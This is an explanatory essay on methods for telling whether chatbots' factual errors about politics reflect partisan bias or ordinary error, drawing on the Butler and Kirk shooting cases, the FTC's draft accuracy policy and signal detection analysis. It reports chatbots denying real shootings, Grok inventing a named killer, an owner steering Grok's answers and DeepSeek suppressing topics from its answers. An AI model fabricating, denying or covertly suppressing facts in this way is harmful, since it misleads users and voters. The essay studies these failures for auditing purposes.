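# Telling political bias from ordinary error when AI models get facts wrong

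## What can make a chatbot get a political fact wrong?

An AI chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Many people now ask chatbots about politics and the news, and some of the answers are wrong. A chatbot may deny an event that happened, misstate a date or a result, or decline to answer. When such an error hurts one party, that party's supporters often take it for political bias, while the company behind the chatbot usually calls it an ordinary malfunction.

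A model's factual errors show political bias if it treats facts differently depending on which side they favour, even after allowing for what the model knows, how recent the event is and which sources it had. An ordinary error would be just as likely if the fact had favoured the other side. A single wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by comparing answers. The right comparison depends on how the model arrived at the answer.

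### The Butler and Kirk shootings

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Users of Meta AI, the chatbot from Facebook's owner, soon posted screenshots of strange replies about the shooting. Cercone and Swann (2024), reporters at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, collected several. One user asked about the assassination attempt and was told that Meta AI could not assist and did not always have current information. The same user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and got a detailed answer. When another user asked why there was so much on Harris and nothing on the shooting, the reply described the shooting as "a fictional event" and the Harris campaign as a real one. Trump urged supporters to "go after Meta and Google" and accused both of trying to rig the election. Donald Trump Jr.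 wrote that Big Tech was interfering to help Harris.

On 30 July, Meta published its explanation in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*. Kaplan, the company's vice president for global policy, wrote that chatbots are unreliable on breaking news because they rely on older training data and because early reports are full of confusion and conspiracy theories. Meta had therefore programmed Meta AI to give a generic reply to questions about the shooting instead of answering them. In "a small number of cases" the chatbot answered anyway, and sometimes denied that the shooting had happened. He called those denials hallucinations, the industry's word for fluent statements that a model generates without support in fact. Kaplan attributed neither the generic replies nor the denials to bias, but conceded that Meta should have updated the replies sooner.

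The screenshots partly support this. Harris announced her campaign on 21 July, eight days after the shooting. A model with no information after June, for example, could not have described the announcement, so Meta AI must have had access to newer material, presumably through web search. Old training data alone therefore cannot explain why users got one story and not the other. The refusal rule can, because it covered the shooting but not the campaign. The "fictional event" reply is harder to explain. The user had asked why there was a gap, and a language model tends to give a reason whether or not the reason is true. Kaplan's post also does not show whether Meta would have written the same rule after an attack on a Democrat. It is the company's own description of its motives, and it contains no counts.

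Other chatbots failed in similar ways that summer. Širovnik (2024), writing for the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts, described a Business Insider test in which ChatGPT answered that "no evidence or credible reports" existed of an attempt on Trump's life in Butler. Some errors were unfavorable to Democrats. When three PolitiFact staff members repeated the users' questions on 29 and 30 July, all three got a summary of the shooting, but one also got a response saying that Harris had not announced a run. On 1 August, Zelly Martin, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, asked Meta's chatbot who the Democratic nominee was, and it named Joe Biden, who had already withdrawn. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, spread false claims about Harris's eligibility for the presidency, and five secretaries of state asked Musk to change how it worked.

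The pattern recurred in September 2025, when a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing activist and Trump ally, at a university in Utah. According to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, a report from the news agency AFP, the X account of Perplexity, an AI search company, posted a day after the killing that nobody had shot Kirk and that he was "still alive". Grok's account described an authentic video of the shooting as a "meme edit" and said Kirk was fine. Grok also named the killer as Michael Mallinson, supposedly a registered Democrat in Utah, and cited CNN and the New York Times. The real Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto.

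A cause common to all the chatbots, such as the difficulty of breaking news, explains the pattern with fewer assumptions than their owners' politics does. Meta, OpenAI, Perplexity and Musk's xAI have different owners with different politics. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* recounts that Musk endorsed Trump in 2024 and has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers were unwelcome. If owners' sympathies drove the denials, Grok would be one of the least likely chatbots to deny the killing of a Trump ally. Grok also falsely accused a supposed Democrat, which would have hurt Democrats if people had believed it.

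This weakens only the simplest partisan explanation, because a model can pick up a lean without its owner putting it there. Companies train on overlapping text from the web and may tune their models in similar ways, so rival products could share a slant. Both of the best-known denials concerned victims on the right, but the news reports don't show how the same products handled an equally sudden attack on a Democrat, which would be the most important comparison. Screenshots are also a poor sample, because people post the answers that outrage them and rarely post correct ones.

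### From training data to the final wording

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a gunman shot at Trump in Butler. The answer depends on a chain of steps, and a fault at almost any of them can produce the same false denial.

Errors can start with the training data. Developers train a model on text collected up to some date, called the training cutoff, and that text contains little or nothing about later events. A model with a cutoff in December 2023 has no information about the July 2024 shooting of Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania. Its training data does include plenty of older text in which reports of a candidate being shot turn out to be rumour or fiction, so a denial may well be the most likely output. Thin coverage of events before the cutoff causes similar but milder errors. If the data covers events that favour one side more fully than events that favour the other, it can also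 create an unintended political difference in the model's errors.

Developers then tune the model. Typically, people or other models rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated highly. Somebody has to decide what deserves a high rating. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that favours light regulation of AI, counts selecting training material and reviewing outputs as editorial judgement, much like a newspaper's. If raters reward caution about all shocking claims, the tuned model may reject true but shocking news, whichever party it helps. If they reward caution mainly when a claim helps one party, the model can end up needing more evidence to accept facts that help that party. A partisan lean in the strict sense could most easily enter at this step, which leaves the model's stored knowledge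 largely intact.

A model on its own has no information about events after its training cutoff, so most current chatbots can also search the web. The system first has to decide whether a question calls for a search, a decision known as search routing. If it doesn't search, the answer rests on the training data, however old. The use of search was also a factor when some chatbots denied the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces.

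When the system does search, it fetches documents and passes them to the model, a step called retrieval, but those documents can be bad. Few reliable reports exist in the first hours after an attack, and Širovnik explains the consequence with the idea of a "data void", which Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft described in 2018. Search engines are built on the assumption that some relevant content exists for every query, so when there is little, the best match may be rubbish. Some of it is put there deliberately. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, warned in 2025 that chatbots were drawing on web pages seeded by "vast networks of malign actors". Retrieval can also be politically biased if the ranking of sources favours outlets that neglect one side's news.

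Even with good documents, a model can confuse an older article with a newer one, merge two people of the same name, or treat a quoted rumour as the reporter's finding. Grok's post about Mallinson might be an example of such a misreading, since it cited real news organisations for something they had not reported, but Grok might equally have invented the claim. To tell which, one would need the list of documents Grok was given.

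Unlike the causes above, refusal rules, which make a chatbot decline to give information, can hide a fact that the system could state correctly. A refusal can come from tuning or from a separate filter that catches certain topics before or after the model runs. Kaplan did not explain which kind Meta used. Google had something comparable in its search box, where safeguards against suggestions about political violence kept the Butler shooting out of autocomplete. Google acknowledged on X that those safeguards were out of date. Such a rule is neutral if it covers political violence against anyone, but it is partisan in effect if its list of sensitive topics is mostly one side's grievances, whatever the people who wrote the list intended.

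The last source of error is wording. A chatbot that finds nothing about an event may say that the event did not happen, which is a much stronger claim than saying that it found nothing. ChatGPT's reply about "no evidence or credible reports" goes partway toward the stronger claim. Chatbots also usually pick each word with some randomness, so they may answer the same question differently on a second try. PolitiFact's staff got better answers than the users whose questions they copied, but a handful of attempts can't show whether chance or Meta's repairs made the difference.

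Finding the faulty step narrows the question considerably, but it does not settle whether the fault is political, because almost every step can fail through either ordinary error or political slant. An investigator who knows that a refusal rule blocked the answer, for example, has little reason to test what the model knows about Butler and can instead check which other events the rule covers.

### Why the cause matters

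A company that misjudges the cause of an error will fix the wrong thing. If Meta had concluded that its model was biased against Trump and had tuned that bias away, the refusal rule would still have blocked the question. Lifting the rule without supplying good sources would have let more of the false denials through. NewsGuard's 2025 audit of ten leading chatbots suggests that, on a larger scale too, fewer refusals can lead to more false answers. The chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics at nearly double the rate of a year earlier, and NewsGuard said a key reason was that they now tended to answer everything instead of sometimes refusing.

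In the United States, the distinction may soon have legal consequences as well. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to ask for public comment (FTC, 2026). The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

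The FTC's proposal rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, outright or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output they can produce. It says customers therefore have "a reasonable expectation that AI systems aim to give truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). A company that secretly steers its system toward some other aim may deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct supposed "historical injustices". Steering a system to comply with a state law can also count as deception, and the agency singles out Colorado's AI Act. Companies may avoid the problem by disclosing the steering, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement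 on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that a sentence "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

Two law firms, Covington on its blog Inside Privacy (2026) and Steptoe, read the draft as generally sparing errors that result from technological limits, such as hallucinations. Arnold & Porter points out that a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often its system hallucinates.

The Butler case shows how hard this line would be to apply. If Kaplan's account is right, the denials were hallucinations and the draft would not cover them. The refusals are less clear. Meta programmed them on purpose, and the reply in the screenshot attributed the refusal to out-of-date information without mentioning a rule. But Kaplan said Meta wanted to avoid false answers, which the FTC wants companies to do. A slant that a model absorbed from its training data would also be hard to classify, because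 it would count as political bias under the definition above even though nobody would have steered the model toward it. The FTC's test depends on what a company designed and disclosed, but outsiders who see only the answers can measure a difference between parties without learning whether anyone intended it.

CyberScoop reported that the FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, and that the draft does not fully explain how the agency would determine that a system is ideologically biased. Three scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute objected that the agency had conflated bias in AI systems with factual deception in marketing. ICLE pointed out that the companies already warn users about errors (OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%") and that policing individual answers would make the agency judge the truth of a potentially vast number of them. Techdirt's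 *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) called the plan unconstitutional, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court wrote that government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression. But the conservative group America First Legal urged the FTC to adopt the statement in full, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to present liberal values as objective truth.

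CyberScoop noticed that the draft doesn't mention Musk's admitted interventions in Grok, which are among the most direct publicly known cases of an owner steering a model. The draft's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of ideological bias. This difference bears on whether the FTC would apply the test evenly.

The Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 7 July, and its entry still showed no effective date at the end of August. The draft currently binds nobody. The law firm BCLP says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and finds it curious that the FTC sought comment on this one.

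Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, barred federal agencies from procuring models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted by Arnold & Porter. The order lists truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as separate principles, and a model can fail either one alone. A chatbot that denies the Butler shooting because its training data predates the event, and would deny an attack on a Democrat just as readily, fails on truth-seeking. Another chatbot might never state a falsehood but fail on neutrality by declining to answer more often when the true answer helps Republicans. Counting false statements would detect only the first failure.

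## What would have to be true for an error to count as political bias?

A chatbot's denial of the Butler shooting showed political bias if the chatbot would have been less likely to deny the shooting had the target been a Democratic candidate. The comparison assumes the same day, the same sort of rally and the same press coverage. If the chatbot would have denied that shooting just as readily, its denial of the real one was an ordinary error.

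An error counts as political bias when the model would have been less likely to make it if the same fact had favoured the other side, with knowledge, recency and sources held equal. The definition uses likelihood because chatbots choose their words partly at random. For example, a model might deny that an attack on a Republican happened in 30 of 100 attempts, but deny an otherwise identical attack on a Democrat in only 10. At most 10 of the 30 denials would have happened anyway, so at least 20 depended on party. Nobody can tell which ones, so a user with a single screenshot can't know whether it shows one of them.

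Nobody can run the comparison directly, because each event happened only one way. Researchers use substitutes such as mirrored pairs, which are two questions that differ only in partisan valence (which side a fact helps or hurts). Writing such a pair requires choosing what to hold constant. A real attack on Kamala Harris would have produced different coverage and rumours, but the definition holds these constant. A model that does worse on one party's facts only because its training data covers them thinly therefore makes politically unequal errors without being biased in this sense. Some critics would reasonably call the thin coverage itself a bias, but that describes what the model was able to learn. The narrower definition is about how the model treats facts when it has the same information about both sides.

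### Outcomes, causes and intentions

People use "bias" to mean unequal error rates, a lean that a model learned in training, or a lean that its developer intended. Any of these can occur without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Unequal error rates are the easiest to establish, because an outsider only has to grade answers. They are also the easiest to produce by accident. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024. A model whose training data ends that summer, and that cannot search the web, has no information about those results. An auditor who counts its errors by party will find that the biggest ones all concern Republican victories, even if nothing in the model responds to party.

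A learned lean is a property of the model itself. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for one in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Using 190,491 tweets by sitting US legislators, Tam found a single direction in the activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, it ranks them correctly about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the activations' component along this direction while the model was writing systematically shifted the output. This is good evidence that the model represents party and that this representation can affect what it writes, but weaker evidence of partisan bias in its factual errors, since any model needs some representation of party to identify a senator's party.

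Evidence that a lean was intended would come from instructions, internal documents or an admission like Musk's about Grok. A model's answers alone can't establish intent. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions fears that governments will push models toward the ruling party's positions, but a government could try this and fail, and a model could have a slant even if its makers worked hard to avoid one.

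There is a serious case for judging by outcomes alone, but that standard has two problems. A voter who hears that a real event never happened is misled to the same degree whatever the cause, and outsiders rarely see how a company trained its model. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera et al., 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and argued that large developers have a responsibility to contain political biases in their models because such biases can influence how people vote. But under an outcome standard, the model in the election example would count as biased just for having a training cutoff. A developer could also meet the standard by making the model worse, for instance by having it decline questions about Democratic victories too.

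Requiring proof of intent, by contrast, would excuse a slant that nobody had noticed and give companies a reason not to look for one. The counterfactual definition requires that party cause a change in how the model treats the fact, but not that anyone intended the change.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* raises a more basic objection, which is that researchers typically define "political bias" as deviation from political neutrality, but neutrality has no clear definition, so the bias has none either. This is a problem for studies of opinions, including the one by Exler and colleagues, because no party's platform is the neutral one. It matters less for factual questions, such as whether a gunman fired at a candidate, because they have right answers. An auditor can check whether a model gets these questions wrong more often when the right answer favours one side.

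### Separating knowledge from reluctance

Suppose an audit finds that a model accepts fewer true claims when they favour party B. The model may be worse at telling true from false among these claims, or it may need more evidence before it accepts them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two explanations.

The method needs both true and false claims. Let H be the share of true claims that the model accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the model separates true from false. The response threshold, written c, measures how much evidence it needs before it calls a claim true:

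d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. When c is zero, the model rejects true claims exactly as often as it accepts false ones. A positive c means the model leans toward rejection.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of the true claims that favour party A and 20% of the false ones. It accepts 65% of the true claims that favour party B, and we compare two cases that differ in the share of false ones it accepts.

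| Claims favouring | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | Sensitivity (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Party B, if the threshold is higher | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Party B, if sensitivity is lower | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, z(65%) is 0.39 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d' is 1.67, almost the same as for party A, while c rises to 0.45. The model tells true claims from false ones about as well as it does for party A, but it has a higher threshold for answering "true", which suggests a lean. In the bottom row, the model is worse at telling party B's true claims from false ones and makes more mistakes of both kinds, so its errors there don't suggest a lean.

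An auditor who asked only about true events would find the same 15-point gap in both situations. Asking only about false claims would be no better. The high-threshold model would accept fewer false claims about party B than about party A, and the low-sensitivity model would accept more. Overall accuracy is the most misleading score. With equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy on party B's claims would be 77.5% with the higher threshold and 65% with the lower sensitivity, against 80% for party A. An auditor who relied on accuracy would therefore see little sign of bias in the high-threshold model, whose pattern is the suspicious one, and would wrongly suspect the model that only lacks knowledge.

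Real models differ in this way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that reached almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

A German case shows how hard it is to interpret one-sided results. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on political questions that contained misinformation. Where GPT had a strong and correct belief, it rejected the misinformation in about 57% of cases concerning the far-right AfD and 52% concerning the left-wing party Die Linke. The study calls GPT's tendency to reject claims related to the AfD excessive, and a high threshold for accepting such claims would explain it. But GPT also held no false beliefs about the AfD in the test,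 so better knowledge may be part of the reason. Testing GPT on true claims that favour the AfD would help to distinguish these explanations.

In people, politics seems to affect the threshold for believing a statement more than the ability to tell true from false. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, define partisan bias as the difference in this threshold, c, between statements that clash with a person's politics and statements that suit them. Across four experiments with 2,423 participants, people told true from false fairly well but had a much lower threshold for statements that suited their politics. This ability was almost unrelated to how partisan their threshold was. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports a similar imbalance. Political agreement had an effect of about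 0.66 on people's overall willingness to believe a statement and only about 0.08 on their ability to judge whether it was true. According to the Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, later work by Gawronski and two colleagues found that bias more often makes people doubt true claims than believe false ones. If models were similar, denials of real events would be the right place to look for bias.

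Political bias depends on the difference between a model's thresholds for the two parties. A high threshold alone is not partisan, since a model that rarely accepts shocking claims will have a high c for both. Refusals can distort the difference. Suppose a model treats claims about both parties alike, but a filter blocks a random fifth of the questions about party B. If the auditor counts each refusal as a failure to accept the claim, H for party B falls from 80% to 64% and F from 20% to 16%. The threshold then appears to rise from 0 to 0.32 although the model itself has not changed, so auditors need to count refusals separately.

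The formulas also fail when a model accepts every true claim, because z(H) is then infinite. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues mention a standard repair that replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), which is 99% for 50 claims. This keeps d' finite but makes it depend partly on how many claims the auditor used, which is a problem for models that get nearly everything right.

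The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally widely for true and false claims. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small open models on factual questions and found that the corresponding assumption failed in all 42 conditions. The slope, which should equal 1, was as low as 0.52. With a slope of 0.6, a rise in threshold alone that cut F from 20% to 10% would cut H only to about 72%, so the fall to 65% in the table would include some loss of sensitivity. Cacioli measured the models' confidence in their own answers, not their acceptance of other people's claims, so the size of this correction for a political audit is unknown. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also changed both measures at once, so auditors should keep it fixed.

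Finally, some models tend to answer "No" regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, asking for example whether using a tool would be a mistake, and found that this tendency accounted for most of the apparent caution in four of 16 models. It cancels out when an auditor compares parties, as long as the questions about each party are worded the same way.

### The objection from prior beliefs

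Requiring more evidence for one party's claims can also be reasonable. Anyone judging a claim combines the evidence with a prior belief about how likely such claims are to be true, so someone who has mostly heard false claims from a source will rightly want more evidence before believing the next one.

A small difference in priors is enough to produce the pattern in the worked example. Under the same assumptions as the formulas, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d', where p is the prior probability that a claim is true and d' is sensitivity. When p is 50%, c is zero, which is party A's threshold. Party B's threshold of 0.45, with a sensitivity of 1.67, corresponds to a p of about 32%. So a perfectly rational judge who expected half of party A's claims and about a third of party B's to be true would appear to lean in the same way. Whether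 one party's claims really are false more often is disputed and depends heavily on who selects them, but the judge would produce this pattern just by expecting that difference, even if it didn't exist.

The choice of questions can have the same effect. Dong and colleagues point out that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. If party B's claims, both true and false, sound less plausible than party A's, the model will accept fewer of both kinds even if it applies the same standard to both parties. The formula gives no way to tell this apart from a stricter standard for party B.

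Psychologists faced this problem in studies of people long before chatbots. They had often reported politically motivated reasoning, in which wanting a particular conclusion distorts how someone handles evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued that two of the standard experiments often can't show it. In one, which they call Outcome Switching, participants read about identical research methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, Party Cues, participants read identical information endorsed by either their own side or the other. Both designs require excludability, which means that the switch changes nothing relevant except political motivation, but it usually changes other things as well.

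*Bayesian or biased?* (2020) gives an example from a 2013 study by Dan Kahan. Participants took a short reasoning test and then rated how valid it was. Some had been told that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when told that people who accept climate change score higher, and participants on the right did the reverse. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could prior beliefs. Even without a political motive, someone who already believed, rightly or wrongly, that sceptics reason poorly would be suspicious of a test on which sceptics score higher. Reversing the reported result changed whether it fit participants' existing beliefs as well as whether it suited their politics.

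Tappin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring the priors. Their participants rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half of the statements favoured each party, and half of each group were true. After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a prior with new evidence, gives the belief each person should then hold. After a TRUE, someone who starts at 50% should move to 67%, and someone who starts at 20% should move only to 33%. If people moved too little mainly when the news was unwelcome, that would be a sign of bias that priors can't explain. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether more analytic thinkers are more biased, and they found little evidence of that. Analytic thinkers generally came closer to the Bayesian answer.

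### Thaler's experiment

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) found a neater solution by giving people messages from which a rational person would learn nothing. One question gave participants the US rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, which was 54 per million, and asked them to guess the rate for 2016. Their guess had to be their median, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each participant then got a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants had to estimate the chance that it came from True News, and better estimates raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

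Someone whose median is 50 believes there is an even chance that the answer is higher. True News and Fake News are therefore each as likely to send "greater than" as "less than", so the message carries no information about which source it came from. A Bayesian would trust both messages equally, however partisan the original guess, because the median already reflects the prior. If Republicans trust "greater than" more (it makes Obama's record look worse) and Democrats trust "less than" more, differing priors can't be the reason.

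Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed 987 participants who had passed attention and comprehension checks. For the party comparison, he left out the 90 who rated both parties equally. On nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, people rated messages that favoured their own party 9.1 points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. Trust in messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the country, fell in between. On the political questions, participants trusted Fake News 6.0 points more than True News, because the false messages pushed them further in the direction they were already wrong. A replication with new participants a year later confirmed the main result.

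The design depends on people reporting their true median. They might have gamed it by giving an extreme first guess, which makes the second question easy, but in the first round they didn't know a second question was coming, and their scores in that round were about the same as in later rounds. People's first guesses might also have understated their partisan beliefs, and the message might have made them think again. Thaler found no sign that they spent longer on welcome news (14.6 seconds on average, against 14.8 for unwelcome news), which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

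It is still disputed how far the result extends to ordinary political news. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that real news doesn't arrive as a message about one's own median estimate. They gave people realistic information about ballot propositions and varied only the order, which shouldn't affect a rational person's final view. Learning a party's endorsement before the arguments rather than after them made no detectable difference, but having to argue for a side did. When people learned their side after reading the information, those who had to argue for a proposition were about 7% more likely to support it than those who had to argue against it. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Motivated reasoning in humans may depend more on arguing than on party.

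### What carries over to models

Political bias, by definition, doesn't require a motive, and the psychological explanation that people get facts wrong to protect an identity doesn't fit models well. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four political studies on ten models without assigning them a persona, and no model's responses correlated strongly with the human ones. The researchers had to drop several models from some or all of the comparisons because those models declined to answer so often. The studies concerned support for policies and the strength of arguments, so they provide little evidence about factual denials, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with a partisan gap is protecting an identity.

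The measurements carry over better. Cacioli treats signal detection as a way to break down a model's performance, not as a theory of how the model thinks, and an audit needs only the breakdown. Dong and colleagues also showed that a model's threshold and sensitivity can move separately. They altered the internal activations of four models, then trained each model to imitate its altered version. This shifted the models' thresholds with no significant change in sensitivity. The models were deciding whether to act, not judging political claims, but the result makes it quite plausible that tuning could raise a model's threshold for one party's facts while leaving its knowledge unchanged.

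The objection from prior beliefs applies fully to models, because a model learns its expectations from text in which some kinds of claim turn out false more often than others. But an investigator can control what evidence a model gets, and priors matter less as evidence accumulates. The judge in the earlier example gives party A's claims a 50% chance of being true and party B's 32%. One report that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true raises these to 67% and 49%, so the judge accepts one claim and rejects the other. Ten independent reports of the same quality raise both above 99%. Reasonable priors could therefore explain a partisan gap in the first confused hour after a shooting, but not why a model given ten such reports still denies the shooting, if it accepts an equivalent event with the politics reversed on the same evidence.

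Thaler's design could work on models too, with some changes. A model has no declared party, so an investigator would compare messages that favour Republicans with messages that favour Democrats. The model's stated median may also be unreliable. To check it, the investigator could ask in many fresh conversations whether the answer lies above or below that number, and adjust the number until the replies split evenly. The method suits only numerical questions on which the model is uncertain, which excludes most of the denials users complain about.

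The hardest case is a slanted prior. A model might weigh new evidence correctly but start from an unfair expectation about one party, learned from lopsided text. Thaler's method would miss this by design because it removes the prior from the comparison. Checking the prior against the facts would catch it. Suppose that, in a fairly chosen set, claims the model rates as 30% likely turn out true 30% of the time for party A but 50% of the time for party B. The model's low expectation of party B is then a politically slanted error, even though it comes from the prior.

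## What does a comparison with matched non-political events show?

When Perplexity's X account denied that anyone had shot Charlie Kirk, it may have made a mistake it would make about any famous person in the day after a shooting. An investigator can check by asking the same chatbot about a similar, non-political killing. If the chatbot denies an athlete's murder as often as an activist's, politics probably isn't the cause. If it denies the activist's murder more often, politics probably matters somehow, but the chatbot could still be treating both political parties alike.

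### Choosing a match

A matched non-political event should resemble the political one in everything that could cause errors regardless of politics. The steps at which a chatbot can go wrong determine which properties to match.

| Property | Error that a mismatch could cause | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Date | One event falls after the training cutoff | Days between the events |
| Early coverage | A search finds too few reliable reports | News articles in the first 24 hours |
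| Prior improbability | The model needs more evidence for the stranger claim | Probability estimate from a model trained before both events |
| Violence | A safety filter blocks one question | Same kind of attack and outcome |
| Fame | The model has little information about one person | Wikipedia page views in the month before |
| Form of question | The wording changes the answer | Same sentence with only the names and places changed |

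In an invented example, a gunman kills a Republican activist at a university on 10 September, and another kills a retired basketball player outside a restaurant on 16 September. The victims' Wikipedia pages had similar numbers of readers in August, and news sites published about as many articles on each killing in the first day. The auditor asks "Did someone shoot this person dead in September?", with the name filled in, 100 times for each victim, in a new conversation each time. Each round of questions starts 24 hours after the killing, because asking about both on the same day would give the chatbot six more days of reporting on the activist. The auditor also asks about killings that never happened, because questions about real killings alone can't show whether a chatbot that wrongly answers no has poor knowledge or a high threshold for answering yes.

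The coverage count stops after a day because politics may itself keep a killing in the news for weeks, and matching total coverage would then remove part of the effect under study. It is harder to decide whether to match on rumours. Political killings probably attract more conspiracy theories than other killings, and an auditor who wants to measure the whole effect of politics on errors should leave that difference in. But an auditor who wants to learn whether the model treats equally well-documented claims differently has to match the quality of the sources too.

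The language of the questions should also stay the same. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French. Between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed when the language changed from English, although some of those models had nearly the same score in English. The Political Compass asks for opinions, and factual answers may vary less between languages.

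### Separating a topic effect from a lean

Suppose the chatbot denies the activist's killing in 30 of 100 attempts and the athlete's in 10 of 100. The 20-point gap is a topic effect, meaning a difference in error rates between political and comparable non-political events. Developers may have tuned the model to be cautious about political violence, or its sources may disagree more. A lean against Republicans would also produce the gap, and this comparison can't rule it out.

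To test for a lean, the auditor needs the killing of a Democratic activist and a second athlete to match it. Let E be the error rate, with R and D for the two activists and R* and D* for their matches:

partisan difference = (E_R − E_R*) − (E_D − E_D*)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Each bracket is the topic effect for one party, and subtracting one from the other removes any part of the effect that the parties share. The error rates below are invented, for three chatbots that each deny the Republican activist's killing 30% of the time.

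| Chatbot | Republican activist | Matched athlete | Democratic activist | Matched athlete | Partisan difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about politics | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Leaning | 30% | 10% | 14% | 10% | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| Short of recent data | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5 − 5 = 0 |

The cautious chatbot makes many more errors about politics, but equally for both parties. The chatbot that lacks recent data has a raw gap of 15 points between the activists, close to the leaning chatbot's 16. In its case, though, the Republican died several months after the Democrat, and errors about the athletes rose by the same 15 points over those months. If the two political killings matched perfectly, the athletes would cancel out and the auditor could compare the activists directly, but real attacks rarely match that well.

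In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that two models, when asked to vote on Swiss referendum proposals, voted no on 83–94% of them, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If the test had included only progressive proposals, this general tendency to vote no would have looked like conservative bias.

The formula assumes that a nuisance such as a later date adds the same number of percentage points to errors about political and non-political events. That may be wrong, and measuring errors in odds instead of percentage points can change the result. The chatbot short of recent data shows no partisan difference in percentage points. But its odds of an error are 29% higher for the Republican activist than for the matched athlete and 59% higher for the Democratic activist, which is a modest difference against Democrats. An auditor should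 therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and be wary of a lean that appears on only one scale.

### How well have audits matched their baselines?

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared sensitive topics with a baseline to look for censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese authorities have suppressed. For 12 topics, the model returned an error message or nothing. For another 72, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither failure occurred on any of the 20 baseline topics.

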